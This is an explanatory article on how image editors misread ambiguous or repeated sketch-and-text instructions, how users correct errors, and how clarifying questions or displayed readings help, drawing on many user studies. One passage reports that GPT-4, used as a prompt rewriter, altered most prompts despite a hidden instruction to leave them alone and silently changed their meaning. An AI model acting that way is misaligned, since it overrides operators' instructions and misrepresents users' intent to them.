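If a system treats a repeated request as two requests, the harm depends on the edit. Making a lamp blue twice is harmless, but enlarging it twice may make it too big, and moving it up twice may lift it too far. Adding is the riskiest, because a sketched cup and the words "add a cup" could easily become two cups. Even removing a cup can go wrong if there is another on the desk, because the system may remove both. No published test measures how often these errors occur, but the wording can reduce the risk. "Turn my sketch into a cup" refers back to the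 drawing, so it repeats the request without seeming to make another one. "Make the lamp as tall as the outline" sets a final height, so applying it twice gives the same result.

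## How people correct a wrong reading over several attempts

If a user sketches a cup, writes "add a cup" and gets two cups, they can see the extra cup but not how the system interpreted the instructions. Most people deal with such mistakes by trial and error. They guess from the picture how the system understood them, then reword the instruction, redraw the marks, resend everything unchanged or give up. The guess is unreliable because a misreading and an execution error can produce the same picture.

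### Correcting the wrong thing

Suppose the left lamp came back taller but no wider only because the editor got the proportions wrong. But the user blames the upward arrow, erases it and types "enlarge the lamp, don't stretch it".

The new instruction doesn't make the editor better at proportions, and it no longer shows which lamp the user means. If the right lamp grows next time, the user may conclude that the system doesn't understand words either. "Don't stretch it" may also backfire with a model that gives too little weight to negation.

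People make the opposite mistake when they treat a misreading as bad drawing. If the system read the arrow as "stretch", sending the same instruction again will probably produce another stretched lamp.

Resending can still be a useful test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user thinks the two explanations are equally likely. An instruction that the system misreads gives a stretched lamp again 90% of the time, and one that it reads correctly does so 40% of the time. If the second picture also shows a stretched lamp:

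P(misreading | stretched again) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

A third stretched lamp would raise the probability of a misreading to 0.84. If the lamp's proportions are right, the user has the picture they wanted and no longer needs to know what went wrong. The test doesn't work on an editor that gets lamps wrong every time, because those errors are as consistent as the ones a misreading causes.

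Users can also describe what is still wrong with the new picture without working out why. "Make the left lamp wider" is a sensible correction whatever the cause. But each further edit could change something else, and the editor could misread the correction too.

### Three gulfs

The design researcher Donald Norman described two gaps between people and the systems they use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the *gulf of execution* as the difficulty of working out how to do what one wants, and the *gulf of evaluation* as the difficulty of interpreting what the system produced. "Execution" here refers to the user's actions, not to execution errors. A user deciding whether to draw an arrow or write a sentence faces the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation can lead the user to mistake a badly drawn lamp for a misreading.

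In Norman's full seven-stage model, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out the actions, carries them out, perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that researchers usually took forming an intention for granted. This hardly mattered when the action was clicking a "bold" button, but a user who types a prompt supplies little except an intention.

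They use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. It consists of three gaps:

- the *capability gap*, not knowing what task to set the model;
- the *instruction gap*, not knowing how to word the request;
- the *intentionality gap*, not knowing what to expect of the result or how to judge it.

Subramonyam and colleagues wrote about language models, but the gaps also apply to image editing. The user with two lamps may not know whether the editor can enlarge one object without changing the rest, whether asking for a "bigger" lamp will keep its proportions, or what size lamp would suit the desk.

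Further attempts can help with all three, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people become attached to the first solution they see, so they make small improvements to it and miss better alternatives. People with only a vague intention may be especially prone to this, because they have little to compare the result with.

### Commands that could not work

In *Scones*, Huang, Schoop and colleagues (2020) built an early system that drew simple scenes from typed commands and revised them turn by turn. They asked 50 people to recreate a target sketch containing four or five objects. Participants took 7.6 turns on average, and the longest sessions often came from people who repeated commands that didn't work.

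One participant tried five times to add a pyramid. Scones had no category for pyramids, but the shape in the target was a tent, which it could draw, so asking for a tent would probably have worked. Another participant, who gave 16 instructions, asked several times for a cloud with three round edges. Rewording this request was unlikely to help, because Scones placed whole objects and could not set the number of curves in a cloud.

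When someone asked for an unsupported object, Scones left the canvas unchanged and showed no error message, so the first participant had no sign that the word was the problem. The participant with the cloud suggested that the system ask questions when it didn't understand or when someone had asked for several revisions.

Current image models recognise far more words, but when they fail to recognise one, the failure can be harder to notice than an unchanged canvas. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes models that produce placeholder imagery when they cannot interpret an unfamiliar input. A user who receives a finished picture may start correcting its colours or layout without realising that the model did not recognise the main word.

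### How prompts change

In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied 169,620 English prompts that people sent to the image service Midjourney in early 2023. Software sorted the prompts into 107,051 threads, each meant to contain one user's attempts at a single picture.

Threads averaged 1.58 prompts, and only 645 had ten or more. Users requested a larger version of a picture for about 0.4 prompts per thread, so at least 60% of threads ended without any such request. The logs don't record what users wanted, but some of those users had probably given up, while others may have been satisfied with the small version or only experimenting.

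In the 645 long threads, prompts grew longer and their sentences more complex. Users also repeated more words and used more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", that add little content. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found evidence that users noticed and added details they had left out, and that they also drifted towards wording that seemed to produce better pictures. Adding "8K" may improve the picture, but it doesn't specify the scene more fully, as added details do.

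By contrast, in experiments where one person repeatedly describes an image so that another can pick it out, the descriptions become much shorter, and the pair settle on their own names for what they see. Both people learn from the exchange, but Midjourney's model didn't, so its users had to do all the adapting.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that prompts converge on a good length, since short ones tended to grow and long ones to shrink. This evidence is weak because they grouped the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first. Even if prompt lengths were random, the threads that grew would tend to have started short. The rise in average length doesn't depend on this grouping.

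### An experiment with a known intent

Researchers need to know what a user intended before they can measure whether better prompts bring a picture closer to it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave each participant a picture to reproduce. Their analysis covers 1,893 people, who made at least ten attempts each in December 2023. Participants earned $4, or $12 if their best result ranked in the top fifth.

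The researchers randomly assigned people to use OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 allowed to rewrite each prompt. People could see the target and their earlier attempts on the screen, but the model did not retain those attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture.

The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each result was to the target. Many diffusion models use this network to encode prompts, but it can also encode pictures. The researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores, because the same prompt can produce pictures of varying quality.

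People using DALL-E 3 came closer to their targets, and their prompts were 24% longer on average. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models:

total gain = gain from running the old prompts on the new model + further gain from using the new prompts

| Prompts written by | Model that drew the pictures | Similarity compared with the first row |
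|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |

DALL-E 3 attempts scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than DALL-E 2 attempts, a modest gain. The better model accounted for about 51% of that gain and the changed prompts for the other 49%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen DALL-E 3 attempt would beat a randomly chosen DALL-E 2 attempt about 55% of the time.

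The even split is a rough estimate. The estimated gain from changed prompts is 0.0079 (p = .024), which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Changing the prompts probably helped, but it could account for anywhere from less than a tenth to about nine tenths of the total gain.

The second row of the table matters most for correcting mistakes because it shows that more detail helps only if the model can use it. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 were longer, and the extra words seemed to be descriptive, but they brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2.

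Less successful participants gained more from the better model than more successful ones did. How much people gained from changing their prompts didn't differ detectably with skill, so ordinary users seem able to adapt without special training.

When GPT-4 automatically rewrote participants' prompts, DALL-E 3 lost 58% of its advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% range 40 to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or slightly changed the meaning. Participants didn't know that this could happen, so someone who saw a hat that GPT-4 had added would have to guess which of their own words had caused it.

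Rewriting may have done more harm than the study measured, because GPT-4 also altered 59% of the comparison group's prompts, though usually by less. It did this even though the researchers had attached a hidden request to leave those prompts alone. The task also put rewriting at a disadvantage. Extra detail is harmful when someone is copying an exact picture, but a user with only a rough idea might welcome it.

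Both DALL-E models are now outdated, and one upgrade in 2023 can't show how much people gain by adapting to a 2026 model. A model that understands ordinary language better might need less adaptation, or longer prompts might help even more with it. Many users also now correct an existing picture instead of describing it from scratch each time. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (2025) studied the same task of recreating a picture through repeated prompts, which could help people restore lost or damaged art. It noted that there was still little research on how much people can improve pictures this way.

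### What users think went wrong

How people revise an instruction depends on why they think the last attempt failed. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) observed 17 artists and hobbyists using an image generator. Ten agreed beforehand that they understood how such tools work. However, five described the tool as searching for online images and combining them, and another five thought it retrieved results from an existing collection.

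Someone who believes this may correct a picture by adding keywords, as if refining a web search. Keywords could help to get a different kind of lamp, but they are a poor way to explain which of two lamps should move and how far.

Several participants blamed their own wording for unexpected results, and one said, "It's all about the prompt". This belief encourages people to keep rewording even when the model can't draw what they want. A user in *RePrompt* (2023) instead suspected the model when a games console was missing, saying "maybe there's no data about Nintendo switch in the AI". Someone who believes that has little reason to try again, although a clearer prompt might have worked.

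Others can't find any explanation. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) tested a tool for making varied sets of pictures, and some people gave up early when they had only prompts to work with. They wanted a varied set of pictures with one doctor in each, but kept getting crowds of diverse doctors. One thought the AI hadn't understood, and another didn't know how to make the request clearer. The wording may have been the problem, because "diverse doctors" can describe a set of pictures or the people in a single picture.

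*How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models* (Di Lodovico, 2025) reports that some of the 20 people interviewed explained Stable Diffusion's pictures by attributing "mental states" to the model. A user who thinks a model is being stubborn might keep repeating a request when the model needs a different description.

People can correct a wrong reading and still misunderstand what caused it. A participant in *PromptCharm* (2024) couldn't work out why a model kept drawing several penguins until changing "playing" to "rolling". The participant concluded that the model had been giving too much attention to "playing". That may be right, but "playing" can also imply more than one penguin, and the same prompt can produce different pictures by chance. Comparing several pictures from each version of the prompt would have been a better test.

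Teaching users how the tools work seems to help, at least in their own opinion. Liu and colleagues gave participants a short illustrated tutorial for some tasks and let them experiment without help on others. Sixteen of the 17 said the tutorial improved their understanding of how AI turns prompts into pictures. After the tutorial, one participant suggested that a request to zoom in had no effect because the model had given priority to other words. This is more realistic than thinking that the model searches the web, though nobody checked whether it was true of that picture.

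Participants reported slightly less confusion with the tutorial (an average of 2.33 out of 5, compared with 2.68 without it) and more satisfaction (3.91 compared with 3.36). These ratings should be treated with caution, because one participant reported no confusion about a task in which the first few pictures left out the cat, its main subject, and admitted only in the interview that it had been a little confusing. Users who hide their confusion from researchers may also be slow to ask a system for help.

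Mahdavi Goloujeh's *Is It AI or Is It Me*, based on interviews with 19 users of an image generator, finds that users have difficulty both getting the AI to match their intent and learning to write prompts.

### When the intent changes

Jahani and colleagues' participants had no reason to prefer another picture to the target, but ordinary users often have reason to prefer a picture other than the one they had in mind. For example, a user might ask for a bigger lamp and like the result when the system moves it to the back of the desk. The system still misread what the user meant at the time, but correcting the error would give the user a picture they like less.

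Gaver, Beaver and Benford argue in *Ambiguity as a resource for design* (2003) that ambiguity can be useful to designers, although researchers who study how people use computers had traditionally seen it as a fault. They distinguish ambiguity of information, context and relationship, which roughly concern what an object shows, the setting that gives it meaning, and a person's attitude to it. Their examples include Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as a sculpture.

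Their argument only partly supports image generators. People looking at *Fountain* can consider several meanings, but an image model has to use one, as with the architect's undecided wall, unless it draws several pictures to compare.

Some evidence suggests that people produce better work when they explore what they want to make. Subramonyam and colleagues describe an early study of artists making still-life drawings. Artists who handled and rearranged the objects or changed their viewpoint produced drawings that experts judged better and more original. But better artists may explore more, and the artists in this study were making their own discoveries rather than accepting a machine's mistakes.

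The case for precision comes from people who work from someone else's drawings. Stacey and Eckert (2003), in *Against Ambiguity*, report that inadequate sketches and other representations cause severe problems in knitwear design. They want notations that show which parts of a design are provisional, so that people can communicate uncertain ideas clearly without having to settle every detail early.

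This removes much of the conflict with Gaver and colleagues. A user who is undecided about the lamp's size can still say so precisely: "Enlarge the left lamp, try three sizes and leave everything else alone." An editor could also treat a dashed outline as an approximate size and a solid one as exact, if users knew the convention.

Users also need more precision as the work progresses. An unexpected lamp can be helpful in the first rough picture of a desk, but it is more likely to be a nuisance once the user has approved the rest of the desk. In Park and colleagues' 2026 study, designers liked text for generating alternatives, but typed requests for local refinements often took repeated trial and error. *Position* (2026) argues that users should shift towards direct manipulation as their requests become more specific, and keep language for whatever they are happy to leave open.

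Comparing the final picture with the user's first intent is a good measure for retouching a nearly finished picture but a poor one for early exploration. Final satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because people who say they like an unexpected result may have become attached to it or grown tired of trying. To check for this, researchers could record each user's intent at the start and have a skilled editor produce a picture that matches it. At the end, the user would choose between that picture and the one they had accepted. Users who chose the editor's version had probably settled for what the system gave them.

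## How a system can check its reading before it draws

A system can check its reading before it produces a finished picture by asking the user a question, showing the reading so that the user can correct it, or offering candidates based on several readings. The table applies each method to the desk with two lamps.

| Method | What the system computes | What the user sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
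| Ask a question | The likely readings, and the question that best separates them | "Should the lamp get bigger all over, or only taller?" | Time to answer, even when the best reading was right |
| Show the reading | One reading, as words or marks | "Enlarge the left lamp and keep its proportions", in a box the user can edit | A few seconds to check every instruction |
| Offer candidates | Several distinct readings, with a picture or preview of each | Desks with a larger lamp, a taller lamp and a raised lamp | More computing, and time to compare pictures |

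### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the best reading is right with probability p, a wrong image costs the user C seconds, and a question takes c seconds to read and answer. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves time on average when:

(1 − p) × C > c

If the system's guess has a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6) and a wrong guess wastes 60 seconds (C = 60), guessing loses 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds on average, so a 10-second question is worth asking. If p were above 0.83, the question would take more time than it saved.

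Many questions resolve only part of the ambiguity in an instruction. In the invented figures for the desk, the chances were 0.5 for enlarging the left lamp, 0.2 each for stretching it and moving it up, and 0.1 for enlarging the right lamp. Asking "Which lamp?" raises the chance of a right reading only from 0.5 to 0.6. That saves 6 seconds on average, less than the 10 seconds the question takes. Asking "Bigger, taller or higher up?" raises the chance to 0.9 and saves 24 seconds on average. The first question helps little, even though the photograph shows two lamps, because the arrow already mostly shows which one the user means.

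The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. If a system gives a 90% probability to a reading that is right 60% of the time, it will calculate that a guess would waste 6 seconds on average, and it won't ask. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models tend to answer questions about pictures when they should ask for clarification. GPT-4o asked on only 44% of the ambiguous questions, and 29% of its requests were about questions that were already clear. An open model trained on examples of when to ask did so on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and only 6% of its requests were about clear ones. Disagreement between the user's words and marks is another sign that a system should ask, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

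### Training an assistant to ask better questions

The most thorough test of clarifying questions for image generation comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, published in October. They define the value of a question as the improvement it should bring:

value = expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result without asking

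Training an assistant on this idea required requests with known gaps. Each request began as a long description of a photograph, which a language model split into separate details. Software then picked 1 to 15 details to hide, favouring the important ones, and the model rewrote the rest as a short request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign but leaves out the black horse and buggy on it.

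The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, received only the short request. It could put questions to a simulated user, another language model that had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote a description for the image model, and a judge checked how many of the missing details it contained:

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details

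In each round of training, the assistant held 32 conversations about each of eight requests. The training method compared each conversation's reward with the average for the same request, so it favoured questions that recovered more detail than usual and gave little credit for details that were easy to guess.

During training, the assistant could ask at most k questions, where k was the number of hidden details. One version trained with a patient user who answered all k questions. Another trained with an impatient user, who could stop at any point and answered about two thirds of the questions on average. The probability that this user would stop by question b, out of a maximum of B, was (b/B)^1.5.

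On 78 new requests with a patient user, the assistants recovered these shares of the hidden details:

| Questions allowed | Untrained (%) | Trained with patient users (%) | Trained with impatient users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| k | 27.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

Training hardly improved the assistants' guesses, so nearly all the benefit came from better questions. Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. In that test, the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1%, and the one trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%.

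The assistants were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they had a budget of 2k questions and could stop early, they asked fewer questions than with a fixed budget of k and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is probably because the number of questions was always set for them in training, so they never practised stopping.

Some of the gain came from asking broader questions. In an audit of the patient-trained assistant, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained at least two hidden details, although the user was told to give one at a time. About 81% of the details in the answers came from questions that named a topic but not the specific property. Broad questions can be efficient, but they leave more work for the person answering.

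### The same assistant with real people

M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained assistant against the untrained one in 456 rounds with 76 people. In each round, a participant tried to reproduce a photograph that stayed on the screen. They wrote a prompt and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked, and then the system generated one picture.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
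|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row measures the improvement over a picture made from the participant's first prompt. The trained assistant nearly doubled that improvement while asking fewer questions and taking about a minute and a half less time. It also generated about half as much text, counting its hidden reasoning, so it took less compute to run. Its advantage was clear on every similarity measure when people answered three to five questions, but not significant on any when they answered none or one.

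People may have stopped earlier because they had already conveyed what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions were tiring. The pictures were better, which favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. Both gains are small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, and similarity scores don't measure how satisfied people were.

The rounds averaged more than seven minutes, and participants saw no picture until the end, so the study doesn't show whether answering questions is a better use of that time than correcting a first attempt. It also tested underspecified requests, not ambiguous ones. The assistant learned to find out missing details, such as what is on a sign, but that doesn't necessarily help it notice that "the lamp" could mean either of two lamps.

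### An editable record of what the system believes

A system can also let users inspect its assumptions. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) presents prototypes that turn a prompt into a *belief graph*. The graph lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, each with a probability and an importance score. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might give a 9% probability that the food is American and a 35% probability that the picture includes a fork. Users can edit these entries or answer questions about them, and the system rewrites the prompt to match.

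Like M R and colleagues, they aimed to fill in missing details, whereas the earlier questions from Mehrabi and colleagues dealt with ambiguity. Their first agent chose each question by a simple score:

score = importance × entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. Suppose four cuisines are equally likely (2 bits of entropy) and cuisine has an importance of 0.9, while eight kinds of wood are equally likely (3 bits) and wood has an importance of 0.2. Multiplying entropy by importance gives cuisine a score of 1.8 and wood a score of 0.6, so the agent asks about the cuisine, although it is less certain about the wood.

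The second agent gave the graph and the conversation to a language model and had it write the question. The third used only the conversation and some principles for good questions, such as avoiding repetition and making questions easy to answer. Each agent asked a simulated user 15 questions. The table shows an automatic score, from 0 to 1, for how well the final pictures matched the full descriptions.

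| Test set | No questions | Scored from the graph | Language model with the graph | Language model with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

The best agent's scores were at least twice as high with questions as without on two of the test sets, but only 1.8 times as high on ImageInWords. The paper's summary is therefore not quite right to describe these scores as at least twice as high.

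Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They ranked four pictures, one made without questions and one from each of three agents, by how well the content matched a target. An agent's picture came first in 79 to 87% of cases, depending on the test set, but random ranking would have put one first 75% of the time. The agents' advantage was much clearer in style, where one of their pictures came first in 84 to 97% of cases.

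A graph could still help users find wrong assumptions, even though the best agent did not use it to choose its questions. In a survey of 143 people who regularly used image generators, 53% thought that a graph of the objects would be likely or very likely to help them, and 60% thought the same of clarifying questions. These are opinions about proposed features, and Hahn and colleagues did not measure whether people could find and correct a mistake in a graph.

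The graph represents the agent's interpretation of the prompt, while a separate model draws the picture. A user could remove the fork from the graph and still find one beside the plate in the picture. Any displayed reading has this problem unless the drawing model uses it.

### Checking how the system read a drawing

The storyboard system in *SketchDynamics* turns rough sketches into short animations. When the vision-language model detects a problem in a sketch, it requests one of four kinds of clarification. They are listed here in order of rising ambiguity:

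| Problem with the sketch | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An uncertain stroke | Confirms or rejects the best guess | Is this line the path of a movement? |
| Several plausible meanings | Chooses between previews | Is the curved arrow a rotation or a decoration? |
| A missing amount | Enters a value | How long does the ball take to travel? |
| A very abstract symbol | Writes a note or uploads a picture | Which star should replace this rough one? |

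Asking for a missing amount deals with underspecification, so the scale combines two problems. It is still useful as a scale of effort, because the user answers with one click when the system has a good guess and supplies more only when it doesn't. The system also stores the answers, so it needn't ask again when the user edits the same sketch.

Eight people each made three animations with these requests. They received 87 requests, about 3.6 per animation, most often to choose between meanings. The participants rated 19 of the 24 results as closer to their intent than the first version, and described the clarification as the turning point in seven cases. Two animations remained unsatisfactory, and both involved physical movement such as bouncing or collision.

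In an earlier stage without clarification, participants considered five of 24 animations failures. The drop from five to two is weak evidence, because different people took part and chose their own subjects. The interviews give better evidence of why participants welcomed the requests. One participant said, "I can see what the AI thinks, and fix it right away." A question with two previews shows the user which readings the system is considering, so it combines all three methods.

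*MagicQuill* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image editor that shows users how it has interpreted their brushstrokes while they are still editing. It has one brush for adding shapes, another for removing them and a third for changing colours. After someone draws with the adding brush, a vision-language model guesses in a word or short phrase what the strokes depict. The guess, such as "cake", appears in the prompt box, where the user can correct it before running the edit. For the colour brush, the model identifies the object under the strokes and the system adds the colour's name, as in "red vase".

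The guess doesn't have to describe the cake's outline, because the image model receives the strokes separately. This avoids much of the loss from translating a whole drawing into a sentence. But the question for the vision-language model assumes that strokes made with the adding brush depict an object. If a user drew the upward arrow beside the lamp with that brush, the guess might well be "arrow". The user would at least see this guess before the system drew an arrow on the desk.

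The researchers trained the guessing model on 24,315 pictures with simulated brush strokes. On 490 test pictures, GPT-4 rated how close the guesses were to the right answer, from 1 (completely different) through 3 (somewhat related) to 5 (exactly the same). MagicQuill averaged 2.71 and GPT-4o 1.98. Thirty people who used the editor rated its accuracy much higher, at 4.07 out of 5. Their drawings may have been easier to recognise than the test outlines, which software had extracted from photographs.

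Showing a guess can save time even if some guesses are wrong. In a test with ten people, an edit took 13.3 seconds on an iPad with the guesses and 17.7 seconds without them. On a computer, the times were 12.5 and 15.5 seconds. The paper doesn't report how often people corrected a guess or how often they missed a wrong one.

A system can also show its reading as marks on the drawing. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes a sketch-animation tool that pauses after grouping the strokes into objects, and again after planning how they will move. At each pause, the tool shows the plan and a summary of the model's interpretation. The planned paths appear on top of the sketch, with points the user can adjust. For the lamp, an outline at the proposed height would be easier to check than a sentence giving its size.

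### Offering several candidates

Producing several pictures helps with a misreading only if they show different readings of the instruction. Four versions of an enlarged left lamp are no use to someone who wanted the lamp moved. Several versions of the same reading may still help with an execution error, because one may be better drawn than the others.

A system that can draw only a fixed number of pictures therefore has to balance the two risks. Suppose the editor draws an instruction properly 60% of the time when it has read it correctly, and the four readings of the lamp instruction have the probabilities given earlier.

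| How the system uses four pictures | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| All four for the best reading | 49% |
| One for each reading | 60% |
| Two for the best reading and one for each of the next two | 66% |

For the last row, the calculation is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the editor were more reliable, drawing each reading once would be the best of these three choices.

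Showing candidate pictures suits people who can recognise what they want but can't easily describe it. M R and colleagues discuss APPO, a method in which users select the pictures they prefer and the system works out how to change the prompt. Its developers found that it had difficulty recovering a key element missing from the original request, because there were too many possibilities to search. If a user wants a caution sign with a horse and buggy but doesn't mention them, the system could produce many signs without showing one. Asking the user what is on the sign could reveal the missing detail.

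A badly drawn candidate can also make the user reject the right reading. Rough previews with labels such as "taller, same width" reduce this risk because the user can choose the change without judging how well it is drawn.

### Interruptions and missing answers

Clarifying questions take time to answer and interrupt the user's work. In the SketchDynamics study, some participants liked entering a duration or speed, while others felt that it interrupted their sketching. Most still found the requests reasonable. The participants were making animations from scratch, so they may have been more patient than someone who wants a stranger removed from a holiday photograph.

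Poor questions make interruptions worse, and raters in Hahn and colleagues' study found faults in up to 14% of each agent's questions. The agent that scored questions from the graph sometimes asked about things it should already have known, such as whether the picture had a cake when the prompt mentioned one. The other two sometimes asked questions that were too long. Asking more also brought diminishing returns, and on one test set two of the main scores levelled off or fell after about ten questions.

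Users may not know the answer even to a good question. Participants in M R and colleagues' study could look at the target photograph, but someone designing a new room may never have thought about the shape of the lamp. Users should therefore be able to answer "no preference" easily, and the system can then choose or offer options.

A question can also help users decide what they want. In the SketchDynamics study, Wen and colleagues found that some people began without a clear goal and formed one when the system gave them options. This is useful early on, but it makes the results harder to judge. If the options influenced what the user wanted, a good match at the end doesn't prove that the system understood the original request.

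Some decisions are better left until there is a picture to look at. In the last stage of the SketchDynamics study, eight people made 55 corrections by drawing or typing on frames of the finished animation. In 10 of the 12 corrected animations, the other parts stayed stable. When corrections are this easy and rarely disturb the rest of the animation, C in the rule for asking is low, and the system should ask less.

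### Simulated users answer too well

A system can train on thousands of conversations with simulated users, but these users are easier to question than real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary language models playing users are predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents had a success rate of 63.6% in customer-service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered the relevant information and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes.

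M R and colleagues guarded against the first problem by telling their simulated user not to volunteer details. In the audit of the patient-trained assistant, only 1% of the details in that user's answers were unprompted. The simulated user still had a complete written description to consult, which no real user has.

The trained assistant's advantage was smaller with people. Across the four similarity measures, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.034 in the human study, compared with 0.040 to 0.195 in the simulations. Part of the difference comes from the first prompts. The participants' prompts had a median length of 74 words, while the simulated requests had one to three sentences, so people had often supplied the missing details before the assistant asked anything. The assistant still had an advantage with real people, which is better evidence than any simulated score. Hahn and colleagues' questions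 lack such evidence, because simulated users answered all of them in the tests of picture quality.

### A right reading, drawn wrongly

Checking a reading does nothing for an editor that can't carry it out. Suppose a question settles the intent completely, but the editor draws a correctly read instruction properly only with probability f. Then asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × f × C > c

With p = 0.6, C = 60 and c = 10, the question saves time only if f is above about 0.42. With a less reliable editor, it usually takes more time than it saves, because the picture is likely to be wrong even after a perfect answer.

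*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes work from early 2025 on a system that asked users how they wanted a messy scene arranged, then produced a picture to confirm that it had understood. Six people rated how well the results matched their intent. Google's Gemini 2.0 averaged 1.40 out of 5 without the questions and 2.97 with the clarified instructions. CLARA's own image tools averaged 2.90. The questions made a large difference for these few users, but neither system reached the middle of the scale.

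The researchers found that Gemini sometimes still drew an unsatisfactory picture from the clarified instructions. A finished picture is therefore also a poor way to confirm a reading, since books on the wrong shelf could mean that the system misread the request or that it read the request correctly but drew it wrong. Showing the written instructions next to the picture would let users tell which error occurred, provided that the image model received those same instructions.

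### Could a check replace repetition?

A system is most likely to make redundant instructions unnecessary if it shows the user how it has read them before it draws. Designers who label an arrow do so in case the system misreads it with complete confidence. Such a system wouldn't ask a question, so the user can't take the lack of one as a sign that it read the arrow correctly. A displayed reading lets the user catch confident mistakes as well as doubtful ones, and it takes less time to check than several finished pictures.

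The system has to show its guess before the user types an extra sentence to explain the drawing. MagicQuill shows its guess during editing, so someone who sketches a dog and sees "dachshund" in the prompt box doesn't need to type a description. For arrows, the system would also have to show the operation, such as "move" or "enlarge".

None of these studies tested whether this reduces repetition. MagicQuill's time savings come closest, but they were measured by comparing a guessed prompt with one the user had to supply. Supplying a prompt often isn't repetition, because an object's name adds information that a rough sketch lacks. In the first stage of the SketchDynamics study, some people added short notes after the system misread their sketches. Comparing the number of these notes with and without the clarification requests would have been a start, but the paper doesn't report it.
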